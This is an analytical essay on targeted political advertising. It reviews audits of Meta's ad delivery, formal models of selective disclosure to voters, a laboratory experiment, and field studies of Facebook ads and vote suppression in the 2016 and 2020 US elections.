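Even a controlled audit can make delivery look skewed when it isn't. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the Variance Reduction System, which Meta built to make the people who see certain advertisements more closely match the eligible audience. The researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white people, but Black people made up only 42% of those who saw the advertisements, an apparent skew of −8 points.

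But Facebook had found accounts for a smaller proportion of the Black people on the lists than of the others. Black people made up 43% of the matched users, who were the eligible audience, so the skew was only about −1 point. Similarly, men were 50% of the people on the lists but 45% of both the matched users and the viewers. Meta's delivery system had worked almost exactly as it was supposed to, and the imbalance had arisen earlier, when Facebook matched names to accounts.

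Meta's system is a practical response to complaints about skew, but Meta presents relevance as a benefit in its public explanation of the auction, since relevant advertisements "often cost less and see more results". Ali and colleagues asked whether a political party should have to pay more to reach people who disagree with it, and neither the system nor the explanation addresses that question.

Public data from New Zealand's 2026 election campaign make it hard to tell whether the parties or Meta's delivery system caused some advertisements to reach only men or only women. Jensen reports that the broadcaster RNZ analysed more than 500 Facebook and Instagram advertisements by the National Party and found that only men had seen 92 of them. Those 92 received up to 3.9 million views in total. The right-wing party ACT had 14 advertisements that only men saw, while the Greens had 13 that only women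 saw. Jensen warns against assuming that the parties chose this, because Meta's system increasingly shows advertisements to the people who respond to them.

The warning makes sense for an audience that is 60% or 70% male, but it is less convincing for one with no women at all. Ali and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which delivery alone produced audiences that were more than 95% women, but these still included some men. If the 92 advertisements received about 3.9 million views, they averaged around 42,000 each, and a female share of just 1% would mean about 420 views by women per advertisement. The absence of women from all 92 is much more likely to come from a setting that excluded them. To confirm this, RNZ would need the gender settings for each advertisement, which the party could publish.

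## Finding out who lacks which information

Commuters and residents who see different advertisements about the bypass may still know the same things, so the second link in the claim, that different messages leave people with different information, needs separate evidence. The kind of evidence needed depends on who is supposed to lack the information and who they are compared with.

### Three informational asymmetries

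The asymmetry that matters most for opinion clustering is between groups of users. To find it, researchers have to test what both groups know. To attribute it to targeting, they also need to know what each group would have known without the advertisements. Suppose 70% of commuters and 40% of residents know that the bypass would save ten minutes a day. If the figures in a similar town without targeted advertisements are 60% and 30%, the advertisements informed both groups but left the 30-point gap unchanged. Advertisements may also teach people very little. When researchers removed political advertisements from users' feeds before the 2020 US election, they detected no effect on political knowledge.

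A second asymmetry is between sender and recipient. A campaign knows its candidate's plans, why it chose a particular voter and what it told her neighbours, while she may not even know who paid for the message. Researchers can look for this asymmetry by asking recipients who sent a message and why they received it, then comparing the answers with the records. *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2024) cites a study of news by Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Nic Newman. People remembered the source of a story 81% of the time if they had gone straight to its website, 47% if they had come through social media and 37% if they had come through a search engine. *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, cites work by Jansen and Krämer, who found that users often do not realise they are being targeted.

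The third asymmetry is between the platform and everyone else. Evidence of it would be a specific question that the platform's staff can answer from internal records but outsiders cannot answer from what it publishes, such as whether the same people saw two advertisements. Persily and Tucker, quoted by van Gils and colleagues, write that platform employees are "the only ones who really know the scale of the problems". Even those employees have records of what people saw and clicked, which don't establish what people learned.

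These asymmetries can occur separately. If a party tells every voter the same half-truth, no group of voters knows more than another, but the party knows more than all of them.

### A candidate who mentions one issue

Whether targeting informs or misleads people depends partly on what they infer from what a message leaves out. Suppose Carla is running against the mayor of a small town, and four issues will decide the election: wind turbines, parking fees, a swimming pool and school hours. Nina, a voter, agrees with the mayor on two of them. She does not know Carla's positions and thinks there is an even chance that Carla agrees with her on each issue. In fact, Carla and Nina agree only about the turbines. Carla's staff know this, so they show Nina a truthful advertisement that covers only the turbines.

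If Nina is trusting, she infers nothing from the silence on the other three issues. She expects to agree with Carla on 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 issues, which is more than the mayor's two, so she votes for Carla.

If Nina is sceptical, she reasons that Carla's staff know her views and would have mentioned anything else she liked. She correctly concludes that she and Carla disagree on the other three issues, and votes for the mayor. Because she knows her own views, she now also knows Carla's position on all four issues.

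Omar agrees with Carla only about parking fees, and the only advertisement he sees is on that issue. If he is sceptical too, he can work out all four positions. The dissimilarity index between the advertisements that Nina and Omar saw is then 1, yet they have the same information about Carla. If both are trusting, the index is still 1, but both overestimate how much they agree with her. A researcher who measured only exposure could not tell these two cases apart.

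Nina's sceptical reasoning works only if Carla could have said more. If an advertisement has room for just one issue, a candidate who agreed with Nina on everything would send her the same message, so Nina learns only that they agree on at least one issue. The chance of no agreement was 1 in 16, so the number of agreements she expects rises from 2 to 2 / (1 − 1/16) = 2.13.

| What Nina assumes | Agreements she expects | Her vote |
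|---|---|---|
| Silence means nothing | 2.5 | Carla |
| There was room for only one issue | 2.13 | Carla |
| Carla would have mentioned every agreement | 1 | The mayor |

Nina could also infer less from Carla's silence if Carla had to show the whole town the same advertisement. Carla might then leave out the pool to avoid annoying Omar, even if Nina liked the plan.

### Models with truthful messages

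In *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, Schipper and Woo (2019) model an election in which candidates can be vague or stay silent on some issues but cannot lie. The voters, like the sceptical Nina, treat silence as bad news. A candidate therefore gains by mentioning every point of agreement with a voter, until only the disagreements go unmentioned. Economists call this *unravelling*. Schipper and Woo prove that if candidates can target their messages, the election result is the same as if voters knew every issue and every position.

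Voters may also never have thought about an issue. If Nina has forgotten that the pool is up for decision, she will not notice that Carla avoids it. The mayor, who agrees with Nina about the pool, has a reason to remind her. Schipper and Woo find that competition is essential for making voters aware of issues, but unnecessary if voters are only unsure where the candidates stand.

Their result can fail if candidates cannot target messages or if voters cannot reason this way. Negative campaigning can then help, because the mayor can tell Nina what Carla has left out. Schipper and Woo find that this works even with public messages in presidential elections, but still requires targeting in parliamentary elections.

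Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, also rules out false statements but reaches a much less favourable conclusion. In her main example, the current policy is 0, and a challenger's policy lies between −1 (left) and 1 (right), with every position equally likely. Left voters' ideal policy is −0.2 and right voters' is 0.4, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of a policy's distance from their ideal. The challenger needs the votes of both groups. No public message can win both, because the two groups never both prefer the challenger's policy to the current one when they have the same information about it.

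The challenger can win by using private messages. The challenger tells left voters only whether the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters only whether it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If the policy is −0.1, both groups hear "yes", and both messages are true. Left voters then expect a policy of −0.1 on average and right voters expect 0.2, so each group thinks the challenger leans its way. Each range is just good enough to win that group's votes. The challenger wins whenever the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which gives a 30% chance of winning, compared with zero for public advertising.

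In almost all of these victories, one group votes against its own interests. If voters knew the exact policy, right voters would reject any policy below 0 and left voters would reject any policy above 0. Two thirds of the winning range lies below 0, so right voters are usually the ones who make this mistake.

The voters in this example know the challenger's strategy, and their expectations are correct on average. Scepticism still does not help them, because a challenger whose policy is ideal for left voters already wins their votes with the vague message and has no reason to be more exact. Vagueness is therefore not a sign of bad news for these voters, although it is for the sceptical Nina.

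Much of the difference from Schipper and Woo comes from two assumptions. In Titova's model only the challenger advertises, and she notes that earlier researchers found that information unravels when the candidates are in the same position. She also looks for the outcome that is best for the challenger, so the 30% is an upper limit. Titova's related paper, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, shows that a game of this kind also has an outcome in which information unravels and everyone acts as if fully informed, so the rules of the game alone do not determine which outcome will occur.

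Titova's model also suggests that division could make targeting more effective. If the ideal policy of voters on the right moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's best chance of winning rises from 30% to 34%. These voters are less satisfied with the current policy, so vaguer promises can win them over. A researcher who found more targeting in divided electorates would have to consider this explanation as well as the possibility that targeting divides voters.

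### A model with false messages

Van Gils and colleagues allow the sender to lie. The sender in their model is an interest group that knows a fact voters do not, such as whether a factory has poisoned a river. If it has, everyone's ideal policy moves one step left, and if it has not, one step right. Moderate voters choose their party according to the fact. Strong partisans, whom the researchers call radicals, prefer the same party either way, but the fact affects whether they think voting is worthwhile. Interest groups can be moderate or radical in the same sense.

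Suppose a left party has a policy of −1 and a far-left voter's ideal policy is initially −2. If the river is poisoned, her ideal becomes −3, and the party is so far from it that she may not vote. If the river is clean, her ideal becomes −1, which is the party's policy. A group that wants the left party to win would therefore like moderates to believe that the river is poisoned and the far-left voter to believe that it is clean.

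A moderate group that has to send everyone the same message will tell the truth, because it wants what moderate voters want. A far-left voter then hears the truth too. If the group can send her a separate message, it has an incentive to mislead her. She knows this, so she ignores whatever it tells her. Targeting therefore causes strong partisans to lose information that would have helped them decide whether to vote.

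Moderates suffer more from not knowing who sent a message. If they know, they can believe a moderate group and ignore a radical one. Otherwise they give every message some weight, so they partly believe the radical group and partly doubt the moderate one. Van Gils and colleagues say that an election *flips* if the winning party would have lost both without any news and with fully informed voters. In their model, this can happen only if voters do not know the sender's political position. Targeting then makes a flip easier, but it cannot cause one by itself.

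Hearing from more senders helps voters identify the truth. In one example with unknown senders, a moderate voter who receives one message gives the truth an average probability of 56%. This rises to 76% with five messages and close to 100% with 25.

### Why the models disagree

Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2020), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, study firms and campaigns that use personal data to choose which true information to show each person. They find that this can benefit both senders and recipients, depending on how much competition senders face and whether recipients are wary of the selection. For example, a parent who sees a candidate's plans for schools may learn more useful information than one who sees a random page of the manifesto. They conclude that requiring consent to collect data is beneficial if competition is weak or lopsided, if recipients are unwary,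 or if firms can charge different people different prices, and harmful otherwise.

| Model | Can senders lie? | Other important assumptions | Effect of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schipper and Woo | No | Voters draw conclusions from silence | Same result as with full information |
| Titova | No | Only the challenger advertises, and gets the best possible outcome | Challenger can win otherwise hopeless elections |
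| Van Gils and colleagues | Yes | Voters get the best possible outcome | Strong partisans lose information |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | No | Competition and wariness vary | Can help both sides |

Titova's challenger misleads voters without lying, so lying alone does not explain the disagreement. Titova notes that targeting could not win these elections if the challenger's claims were impossible to verify. Verifiability also explains why van Gils and colleagues find that knowing the sender prevents a flip, while Titova does not. Voters can ignore an unsupported claim from someone they distrust, but true evidence is harder to ignore, even when it is incomplete.

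Schipper and Woo make the most demanding assumption. Nina can learn from what a message omits only if she knows that Carla's staff chose the message for her, knew her views and could have said more. Research on people who do not notice targeting suggests that many voters do not know that messages are chosen for them. Real campaigns also mix true, vague and false statements, so no single model covers them. The optimistic result describes what voters could learn if they understood targeting very well, and it would be risky to assume that most of them do.

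### A laboratory test

Van Gils and colleagues tested a simpler version of their model on 432 people in Vienna, most of them students, who played for money. In each round, one player (the sender) learned whether the "state" was One or Two and sent messages about it to three voters. Two voters had the same interests and formed the majority, while the third had the opposite interests. The sender had a two-thirds chance of sharing the majority's interests. Voters earned 90 points for the choice that suited them in the true state, 27 for the wrong one and 60 for abstaining.

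When senders could target their messages and voters did not know the sender's interests, senders on the majority's side told the majority the truth 88% of the time and the minority voter 60% of the time. When they had to send everyone the same message, they told the minority voter the truth 85% of the time. The model predicts this increase. But having to send a single message also made senders on the minority's side tell their own voter the truth less often, 40% of the time instead of 70%, because they could no longer mislead the majority without misleading her too.

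The average points that voters earned show how much useful information got through:

| Conditions | Majority voters | Minority voters |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted messages, sender's interests hidden | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| One message for all, interests hidden | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| Targeted messages, interests known | 77.3 | 66.6 |
| One message for all, interests known | 75.9 | 77.2 |

Minority voters who received targeted messages from unknown senders earned barely more than the 60 points they could have earned by always abstaining, so the messages barely helped them. They earned far more when the message was public and they knew the sender's interests. Neither making the message public nor revealing the sender's interests had a clear effect on them by itself. The paper reports that revealing the sender's interests significantly raised minority voters' earnings, but the estimated overall gain of 5.1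 points has a standard error of 3.4, which is too large to rule out chance.

The experiment supports the idea that targeting can leave one group with less usable information than another. However, the players knew the rules, the pay-offs and the odds that a sender was on their side, and they had 40 rounds of practice at each game. Voters have none of these advantages. Senders also could not stay silent, so the experiment does not test whether people become sceptical when a sender says nothing.

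### Information about opportunities

Voters know that there is an election and that the candidates have positions. Someone who never sees an advertisement for a course or a job may not know that it exists, so they have no reason to be sceptical about not hearing of it. Rivals also have no clear reason to supply the missing information, whereas the mayor does when Carla avoids talking about the pool.

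Quaresmini and colleagues cite *Auditing for racial discrimination in the delivery of education ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) among the studies showing that targeting and auctions can give groups systematically different access to opportunities. A person who doesn't learn which courses are open to her can miss out on a place, even if her opinions stay the same. An audit of this kind is therefore relevant to informational asymmetry but provides little evidence about opinion clustering.

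People also hear about courses from teachers and friends. If an advertisement reaches 20% of one group and 10% of another, and half of each group would have heard about the course anyway, then 60% of the first group and 55% of the second know about it. The gap in knowledge is five percentage points, half the gap in exposure. Among people without such contacts, the gap is the full ten points, so the same skew in advertising does more harm to groups that have few other sources.

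### Missing concepts

Some writers argue that targeting can deprive people of more than facts. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *hermeneutical injustice* for the disadvantage of people who cannot make sense of an important part of their lives because their society lacks, or does not share with them, the concepts they need. ("Hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation.)

Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl apply this idea to profiling in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025). In Quaresmini and colleagues' summary, personalisation can isolate people in similar situations from one another, making it harder for them to recognise a shared problem. A woman who reads a newspaper's job pages can see which posts the paper advertises to men, but on a platform she sees only her own advertisements. She and thousands of other women may blame bad luck for the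 lack of good offers because none of them can compare her screen with a man's.

Quaresmini and colleagues distinguish two ways advertising could do this kind of harm. In *hermeneutical deprivation*, a useful concept never reaches a group. For example, campaigns about Alzheimer's disease often target older people, so a younger person with early symptoms may not connect them with dementia or look for care. In *hermeneutical distortion*, people see a crude version of a concept so often that they misapply it. The researchers give the example of advertisements about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that consist of broad symptom checklists, from which many people might wrongly diagnose themselves.

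The argument is plausible, but a skewed audience is not enough to prove it. A researcher would also have to show that people who missed the message lack the concept and cannot get it elsewhere. Quaresmini and colleagues propose a suitable experiment, in which researchers would vary how often people see an advertisement and how it frames the subject, then ask them to apply the idea to a new situation and explain it in their own words. They have not run this experiment, and their own evidence comes from an old survey and a simulation.

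#### The AIDS surveys of 1986–87

The survey data come from British evaluations of advertising about AIDS. Quaresmini and colleagues combined eight versions of the questionnaire and grouped 3,199 respondents by the sex of their sexual partners in the previous year. They counted 19.9% of the 1,102 people with any same-sex partner as exposed to the information, compared with 5.8% of the 2,097 who had only opposite-sex partners. They interpret this gap as a sign of targeting that may have left heterosexual people with less access to ideas about prevention.

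These large numbers make the comparison look stronger than it is, because the two groups mostly answered different questionnaires. In the same-sex group, 88% answered one of four versions, and in the opposite-sex group, 99% answered one of the other four. If the versions covered different sources of information, or went out at different stages of the campaign, that alone could produce the gap. "Exposure" included newspaper articles and talking with friends as well as advertising.

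Other results are even less informative. Among those exposed, 20.6% had both reduced their number of partners and used condoms, compared with 25.6% of those not exposed. This comparison included only 34 exposed people, and a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.57). Between 91% and 97% of people in the two groups had no recorded answer about condoms. The counts are also hard to reconcile, since the paper lists 109 people who answered that question but gives results that depend on it for 159.

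The researchers looked for distortion using a question about whether newspapers had been too sensational about AIDS. People who agreed tended to be less worried about the disease but, as the researchers acknowledge, they may have found the coverage sensational because they were already less worried. The question was also about news rather than advertising. Exposed and unexposed people gave similar answers (p = 0.82), which does not support the idea that repeated messages had distorted anyone's understanding.

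The clearest finding is that people reported different levels of awareness depending on whether the question about infected blood mentioned "people who need blood transfusions" or "haemophiliacs". The effect was small but appeared in both groups. It shows that awareness depends on how one describes a risk, which is relevant to the argument about concepts but does not involve targeting.

Quaresmini and colleagues present the data as an illustration and make no causal claim. The data predate online advertising, and nobody in 1986 was choosing an audience by auction or adjusting messages according to clicks.

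#### The simulations

In the simulations, a platform decides whether to show an advertisement to members of two groups, A and B. It earns money from clicks, but it also counts a cost when people miss the advertisement or fail to understand it. Without any fairness rule, it shows the advertisement to a user if

p ≥ [β − γξ + γω(1 − ρ) − γθρ] / α

where p is the chance of a click, α the value of a click, β the value of showing something else, and ρ the chance that the user will understand the advertisement. The platform gains θ when someone understands it, and loses ω when someone misunderstands it and ξ when it withholds the advertisement. The weight γ determines how much these three count compared with money.

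Group A gets the advertisement more often than group B in all the main simulations, and in some of them the difference exceeds ten percentage points. Rules that require equal treatment bring the difference close to zero and reduce the value the platform is trying to maximise by at most about 2%. If the platform places a large weight on understanding and there is no such rule, it can instead concentrate the advertisement on the disadvantaged group.

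The initial gap follows almost directly from the numbers that Quaresmini and colleagues chose. In their standard settings, the alternative advertisement is worth 0.03 for a member of A and 0.05 for a member of B. The platform therefore shows the advertisement to the average member of A only if their chance of clicking is at least 14%, and to the average member of B only if it is at least 24%. Leaving out the terms for understanding changes these thresholds by less than half a percentage point. Members of B are less likely to see the advertisement because other advertisers value them more, much as shops outbid the science-careers website to reach women. The simulation shows that a platform with these priorities would produce the gap, but nobody has measured whether real platforms or users have them.

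The researchers' fairness test also allows large differences in what people understand. It requires the platform to reach the same share of each group, and the same share of those in each group who would understand the advertisement. If 400 of 1,000 people in A and 700 of 1,000 in B would understand it, a platform that shows the advertisement to 500 people chosen at random from each group meets both requirements. On average, 200 people in A and 350 in B will see and understand it.

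## Testing whether targeted advertising changes opinions and votes

Researchers have to measure opinions and votes to test the third link in the claim, from different information to different opinions, because an advertisement can teach people something without changing their minds, or the reverse. What they learn depends on whether they test one message, the tailoring of messages to their recipients or a whole campaign's advertising.

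### One message, tailored messages and whole campaigns

Suppose a party has one advertisement about hospitals and another about schools, and there are equal numbers of older and younger voters. The table shows how many percentage points each advertisement adds to the party's support among the people who see it.

| Advertisement | Older voters | Younger voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 4 | 2 | 3 |
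| Schools | 1 | 3 | 2 |

To test one message, researchers show it to a randomly chosen group, show everyone else something unrelated, and compare the two groups. For the hospital advertisement, they would find an average effect of 3 points. The party would get this persuasive effect without knowing anybody's age.

If the party tailors its advertising, it shows the hospital advertisement to older voters and the schools advertisement to younger ones, for an average effect of 3.5 points. Tailoring has added only 0.5 points to what the best single advertisement achieves. In general, if tᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i,

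gain from tailoring = mean of [maxₘ tᵢ(m)] − maxₘ [mean of tᵢ(m)]

If the same message works best for everybody, the gain is zero, however persuasive the message is.

The gain from tailoring looks larger against a weaker baseline. If the party picked an advertisement at random for each voter, the average effect would be 2.5 points, so tailoring would seem to add 1 point. If it gave each group the wrong advertisement, the average would be 1.5 points, and tailoring would seem to add 2. Only the comparison with the best single advertisement measures what the party would lose if it had to show everyone the same one.

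The effect of a whole campaign on the electorate also differs from the effect of one advertisement on the people who see it. If the hospital advertisement reaches 20% of voters, and half of them would have heard the same promise on television, it raises support across the electorate by about 0.3 points, not 3. The other party's advertisements may cancel some of this gain, and a tenth viewing probably adds less than the first. Researchers can measure the combined effect only by adding or removing all the advertisements for randomly chosen people.

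### Removing political advertisements before the 2020 election

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run during the last six weeks of the 2020 US presidential campaign. The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as González-Bailón and colleagues' study of political news. Meta paid for the research, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

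The researchers studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On Facebook, 8,736 people saw no political advertisements from 24 September to 3 November. Another 8,708 saw no list-targeted ones (those aimed through custom or lookalike audiences), and 19,462 kept their normal feeds. On Instagram, the researchers only compared people who saw no political advertisements with people who saw the usual ones. The platform replaced each removed advertisement with the next in line, so the total number stayed the same. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about advertising.

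#### Who saw which advertisements

The average Facebook user with a normal feed saw 23 political advertisements a week, but the median was 9, and the top 1% of users saw at least 175. On Instagram, the average was 6 a week and the median about 2. Over the whole period, the average Facebook user saw 72 different political advertisements a total of 132 times.

Democrats and Republicans saw very different presidential advertisements, and removing the advertisements removed that difference. Under a broad definition based on the advertisements' text, 92% of the presidential advertisements shown to Democrats favoured Joe Biden, compared with 34% of those shown to Republicans. If all the advertisements for each candidate are treated as a single set, the dissimilarity index between the two parties' advertisement views is 0.57. Under a narrower definition based on the sponsors' financial ties, the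 shares were 93% and 17%, and the index is 0.76.

The campaigns did not concentrate on people who might change their minds. Independents saw the fewest political advertisements, and undecided voters saw fewer than decided voters. The aim was to raise donations in about 46% of presidential advertisements, to persuade in 26% and to collect personal details in 17%. Persuasion was the most common aim only in advertisements shown to the other party's supporters.

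List-targeted advertisements made up 62% of all political advertising that Facebook users saw, and 73% or 90% of presidential advertising, depending on the definition. Allcott and colleagues suggest that campaigns may have deliberately used lists to reach their own supporters. Targeting by sex was less common. Across all adult American Facebook users, 74% of political advertisements had audiences that were 40% to 60% male, but about 15% reached almost only men or almost only women.

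#### Results

The researchers surveyed participants before the removal and again just after the election. They tested nine main outcomes, including knowledge of politics, affective polarisation and issue polarisation. For issue polarisation, they measured how closely each person's opinions on eight subjects, such as immigration and policing, matched those of their party. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant effect on any of the nine outcomes.

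| Outcome | Effects larger than this are outside the 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, affective polarisation, issue polarisation, belief in the election's legitimacy, participation in politics | 0.043 standard deviations |
| Opinion of Trump | 0.024 standard deviations |
| Turnout, as participants reported it | 0.69 percentage points |
| Vote for Trump, with all political advertisements removed | 2.7 net votes per 100 people |

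A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.043 standard deviations is about one point. For the last row, the researchers counted a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, so a person who switches from Biden to Trump adds two votes to Trump's net total.

The turnout limit is 0.69 percentage points. The manuscript gives it as 0.0069 "percentage points", but its calculation of voters gained per dollar works only if such figures are proportions. The Cato Institute brief on the study reports the same number of voters per dollar as the manuscript.

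One result went against the general pattern, but it was probably due to chance. Removing only the list-targeted advertisements seemed to raise Trump's vote by 2.7 net votes per 100 people (p = 0.0069). The researchers ran 27 such tests, covering nine outcomes in three comparisons. If the tests were independent and no effects existed, there would be a 17% chance of at least one result this extreme. Removing all political advertisements, including the list-targeted ones, had no such effect. The apparent effect also came from people who would have seen few political advertisements anyway.

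#### How much the null results exclude

These results count against the claim that targeted advertising made Americans more polarised in the autumn of 2020. The study had many participants and the two sides' advertisements differed sharply, yet after six weeks without them people were about as polarised as before. The results were similar for people who would have seen the most advertisements.

Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The limits therefore rule out effects larger than about two years' growth, but the study could have missed an effect equal to one year's growth.

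The study also estimates effects on votes less precisely than effects on attitudes. The average effect on Trump's vote could be zero even if advertisements pushed Democrats towards Biden and Republicans towards Trump, so the researchers also estimated the effect of seeing the advertisements on each party's supporters. It was 2.3 net votes for Biden per 100 Democrats and 1.3 for Trump per 100 Republicans. (One sentence in the manuscript reverses the sign of the first figure, but the table and the cost calculation use the sign given here.) Neither estimate is statistically significant. Together they imply that the advertisements widened the voting gap between Democrats and Republicans by 3.6 net votes per 100 people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 7.8. An increase of 3.6 is small compared with the existing gap, which would be 200 if everyone voted for their own party, but the study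 cannot rule it out.

The results also do not show that the campaigns wasted their money. Facebook advertising was so cheap that the extra presidential advertising the average user saw for their own party, compared with the other, cost only about $1.39. The upper limit for such advertising is 30 net votes per $1,000, while an earlier study estimated 6 per $1,000 for television. Facebook advertisements could therefore have been five times as cost-effective as television and still had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

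#### What six weeks cannot show

Participants kept any opinions they had already formed from years of earlier advertisements. By September 2020, most Americans also had a settled view of Trump, and advertisements might have more influence before people make up their minds.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer advertising programme, aimed at more persuadable people, in the same campaign. The $8.9 million programme ran for eight months on social media in five contested states, among 2 million voters whom the researchers considered persuadable and not very well informed. It had no detectable effect on average turnout, but its effects differed between groups of voters.

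Advertising may matter more in elections that get less attention. Allcott and colleagues compared their result with those of earlier experiments by calculating the net votes gained per 1,000 views. Their American estimate was 0.35, while the estimate for Facebook advertisements about the performance of incumbents in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections was 23. The Mexican estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 51, but the American result may not apply there.

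Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everybody. If an advertisement raises money that a campaign spends on canvassing, the canvassers visit both people who saw the advertisement and people who did not, so comparing the two groups does not reveal the canvassing's effect. The same problem arises when the evening news covers an outrageous advertisement, or when people discuss advertisements with friends whose feeds the researchers did not change.

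Only about one in 200 of the Facebook users Meta invited completed the first survey. The researchers weighted the sample to match Facebook's users in characteristics such as race, education and party, but people willing to take part in such a study may differ from other users in ways the weighting did not correct.

### Vote-suppressing advertisements in 2016

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) examined Facebook advertisements meant to discourage people from voting in the 2016 presidential election, in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. About 13,500 volunteers installed a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw in the last six weeks of the campaign, and 10,441 of them completed a survey. The researchers later linked this information to official voting records.

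Researchers looked for four kinds of message: calls to boycott the election, false information about voting, promotion of minor candidates, and attacks on the candidate from the viewer's own side. They counted 59,771 such advertisements, all from groups that had not reported campaign activity to the federal authorities. The groups included the Internet Research Agency, which in one advertisement posed as a Black organisation and told people not to vote.

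Non-white people in contested states saw the most of these advertisements, especially in counties where minorities made up most of the voting-age population. UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* puts their exposure at four times that of their white neighbours. Kim and colleagues still found this pattern after controlling for income, education and party, but did not find it in other political advertisements.

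To estimate the effect on turnout, the researchers compared people who had seen a vote-suppressing advertisement with people who had not, weighting the unexposed group to match the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including race, party and voting history. Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower in the exposed group (65.89%) than in the unexposed group (67.75%).

Kim and colleagues write that this amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That figure is far too high because it is 1.86% of all the roughly 250 million Americans of voting age, as if every one of them had seen such an advertisement. If a tenth had seen one, the loss would be about 470,000 votes. The estimated loss could change the result only if most of it fell in the few closest states.

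#### Confounding

The difference in turnout is only correlated with exposure to the advertisements, so something else may have caused it. Kim and colleagues argue that exposure is free of self-selection because users do not choose their advertisements. But advertisers and Facebook choose recipients partly based on users' past behaviour. Someone who has lost faith in politics may like pages that lead to them being shown a "boycott the election" advertisement, and may already have planned not to vote.

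A small hidden difference between the groups could produce the turnout gap the researchers found, even if the advertisements had no effect. Suppose that 50% of disillusioned people vote and 70% of others do. If 20% of the exposed group are disillusioned, compared with 10.7% of the unexposed group, turnout will be 66% in the first group and 67.9% in the second, which is almost exactly the observed gap.

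Matching people on voting history and political opinions should remove much of this problem. The researchers also checked turnout in 2012, which the 2016 advertisements could not have affected, and found no sign of a false effect. They concluded from a further analysis that a hidden factor of plausible strength was unlikely to account for the gap. These checks make confounding less likely but cannot rule it out.

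The choice of comparison group raises more doubt, because the main result depends on combining people who had seen other political advertisements with people who had seen none. When Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with each of these groups separately, they found no significant difference in turnout, although it was lower in the exposed group than among people who had seen other political advertisements. If vote-suppressing advertisements keep people at home, the clearest sign would be lower turnout than among people who had seen no political advertisements. The separate comparisons used fewer people, however, so they could have missed a real effect.

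The turnout data are also uncertain, because a missing voting record can mean either that a person did not vote or that the researchers failed to find them. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the missing cases. If the model's errors differed between people who had seen the advertisements and people who had not, they could create or hide a turnout gap of one or two points.

The estimates for the targeted groups are much larger. Among non-white people in minority counties of contested states, exposure was associated with turnout 17.3 percentage points lower. It is hard to believe that a few advertisements could reduce turnout that much, even though advertisements aimed at a particular group could well affect it more than others. The drop is larger than the gap between white and non-white turnout nationwide in 2016, which was about 12 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge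 that some subgroup estimates are imprecise. Hidden differences between exposed and unexposed people could also be greatest in these groups, because advertisers chose them most deliberately.

### Advertising prices and votes in 2016

*Politics in the facebook era* (Liberini, Redoano and colleagues, 2025) reports more dramatic effects in the same election. It found that targeted Facebook advertisements made Democrats less likely to vote for Hillary Clinton, and made Republicans and residents of Republican or contested states more likely to switch to Trump. In the paper's simulations, Trump benefited most.

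The researchers used advertising prices to estimate exposure to political advertising because they did not know which advertisements anyone had seen. According to slides for an earlier version, Liberini, Redoano and colleagues' *Politics in the Facebook Era* (2022), they matched respondents in a national election survey to Facebook audiences with the same location, politics and demographics, such as liberal women in Ohio. They then collected the daily price of advertising to each audience. Campaigns that join the auction for an audience push the price up, so a rising price suggests more political advertising.

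Shops also bid to advertise to the people political campaigns target, which affects ad prices. To remove this effect, the researchers divided the price of reaching, for example, liberal women in Ohio by the price of reaching all women in Ohio, and tracked the ratio over time. They assumed that businesses selling things liberals like would not change their bids during the campaign. They then checked whether, when the ratio rose, people who used Facebook for political news changed their voting plans more or less than other people did.

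An advertising price is only indirect evidence of what people saw, because it does not show which party paid or whether a particular person in the audience saw an advertisement. Campaigns also tend to increase several activities at the same time. If Trump's staff bought more advertisements aimed at conservatives in Ohio in the week of a big rally there, people who follow politics on Facebook would see more advertisements and more posts, videos and news about the rally. The researchers controlled for television advertising and other media use, but not for unpaid political posts on Facebook. Their comparison may therefore partly measure the influence of Facebook as a whole during an intense campaign.

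### Whether the studies conflict

Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect in 2020, while both studies of 2016 found harmful effects. These results can all be correct, because the researchers studied different advertisements. In 2020, Democrats and Republicans mostly saw requests for money from their own side. Kim and colleagues selected messages that were meant to discourage people from voting and came from groups that hid their identity. In 2018, Facebook introduced a public advertising library and checks on political advertisers, which made it harder for such groups to hide.

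Even if vote-suppressing advertisements were still common in 2020, their effect could easily be too small to detect in an average across all users. If 5% of people saw one and became 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote, average turnout would fall by 0.09 points, far too little for Allcott and colleagues to detect. Their experiment also removed advertisements that encourage voting along with those that discourage it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. And it removed only advertisements that Meta's classifier labelled as political, so disguised ones might have remained.

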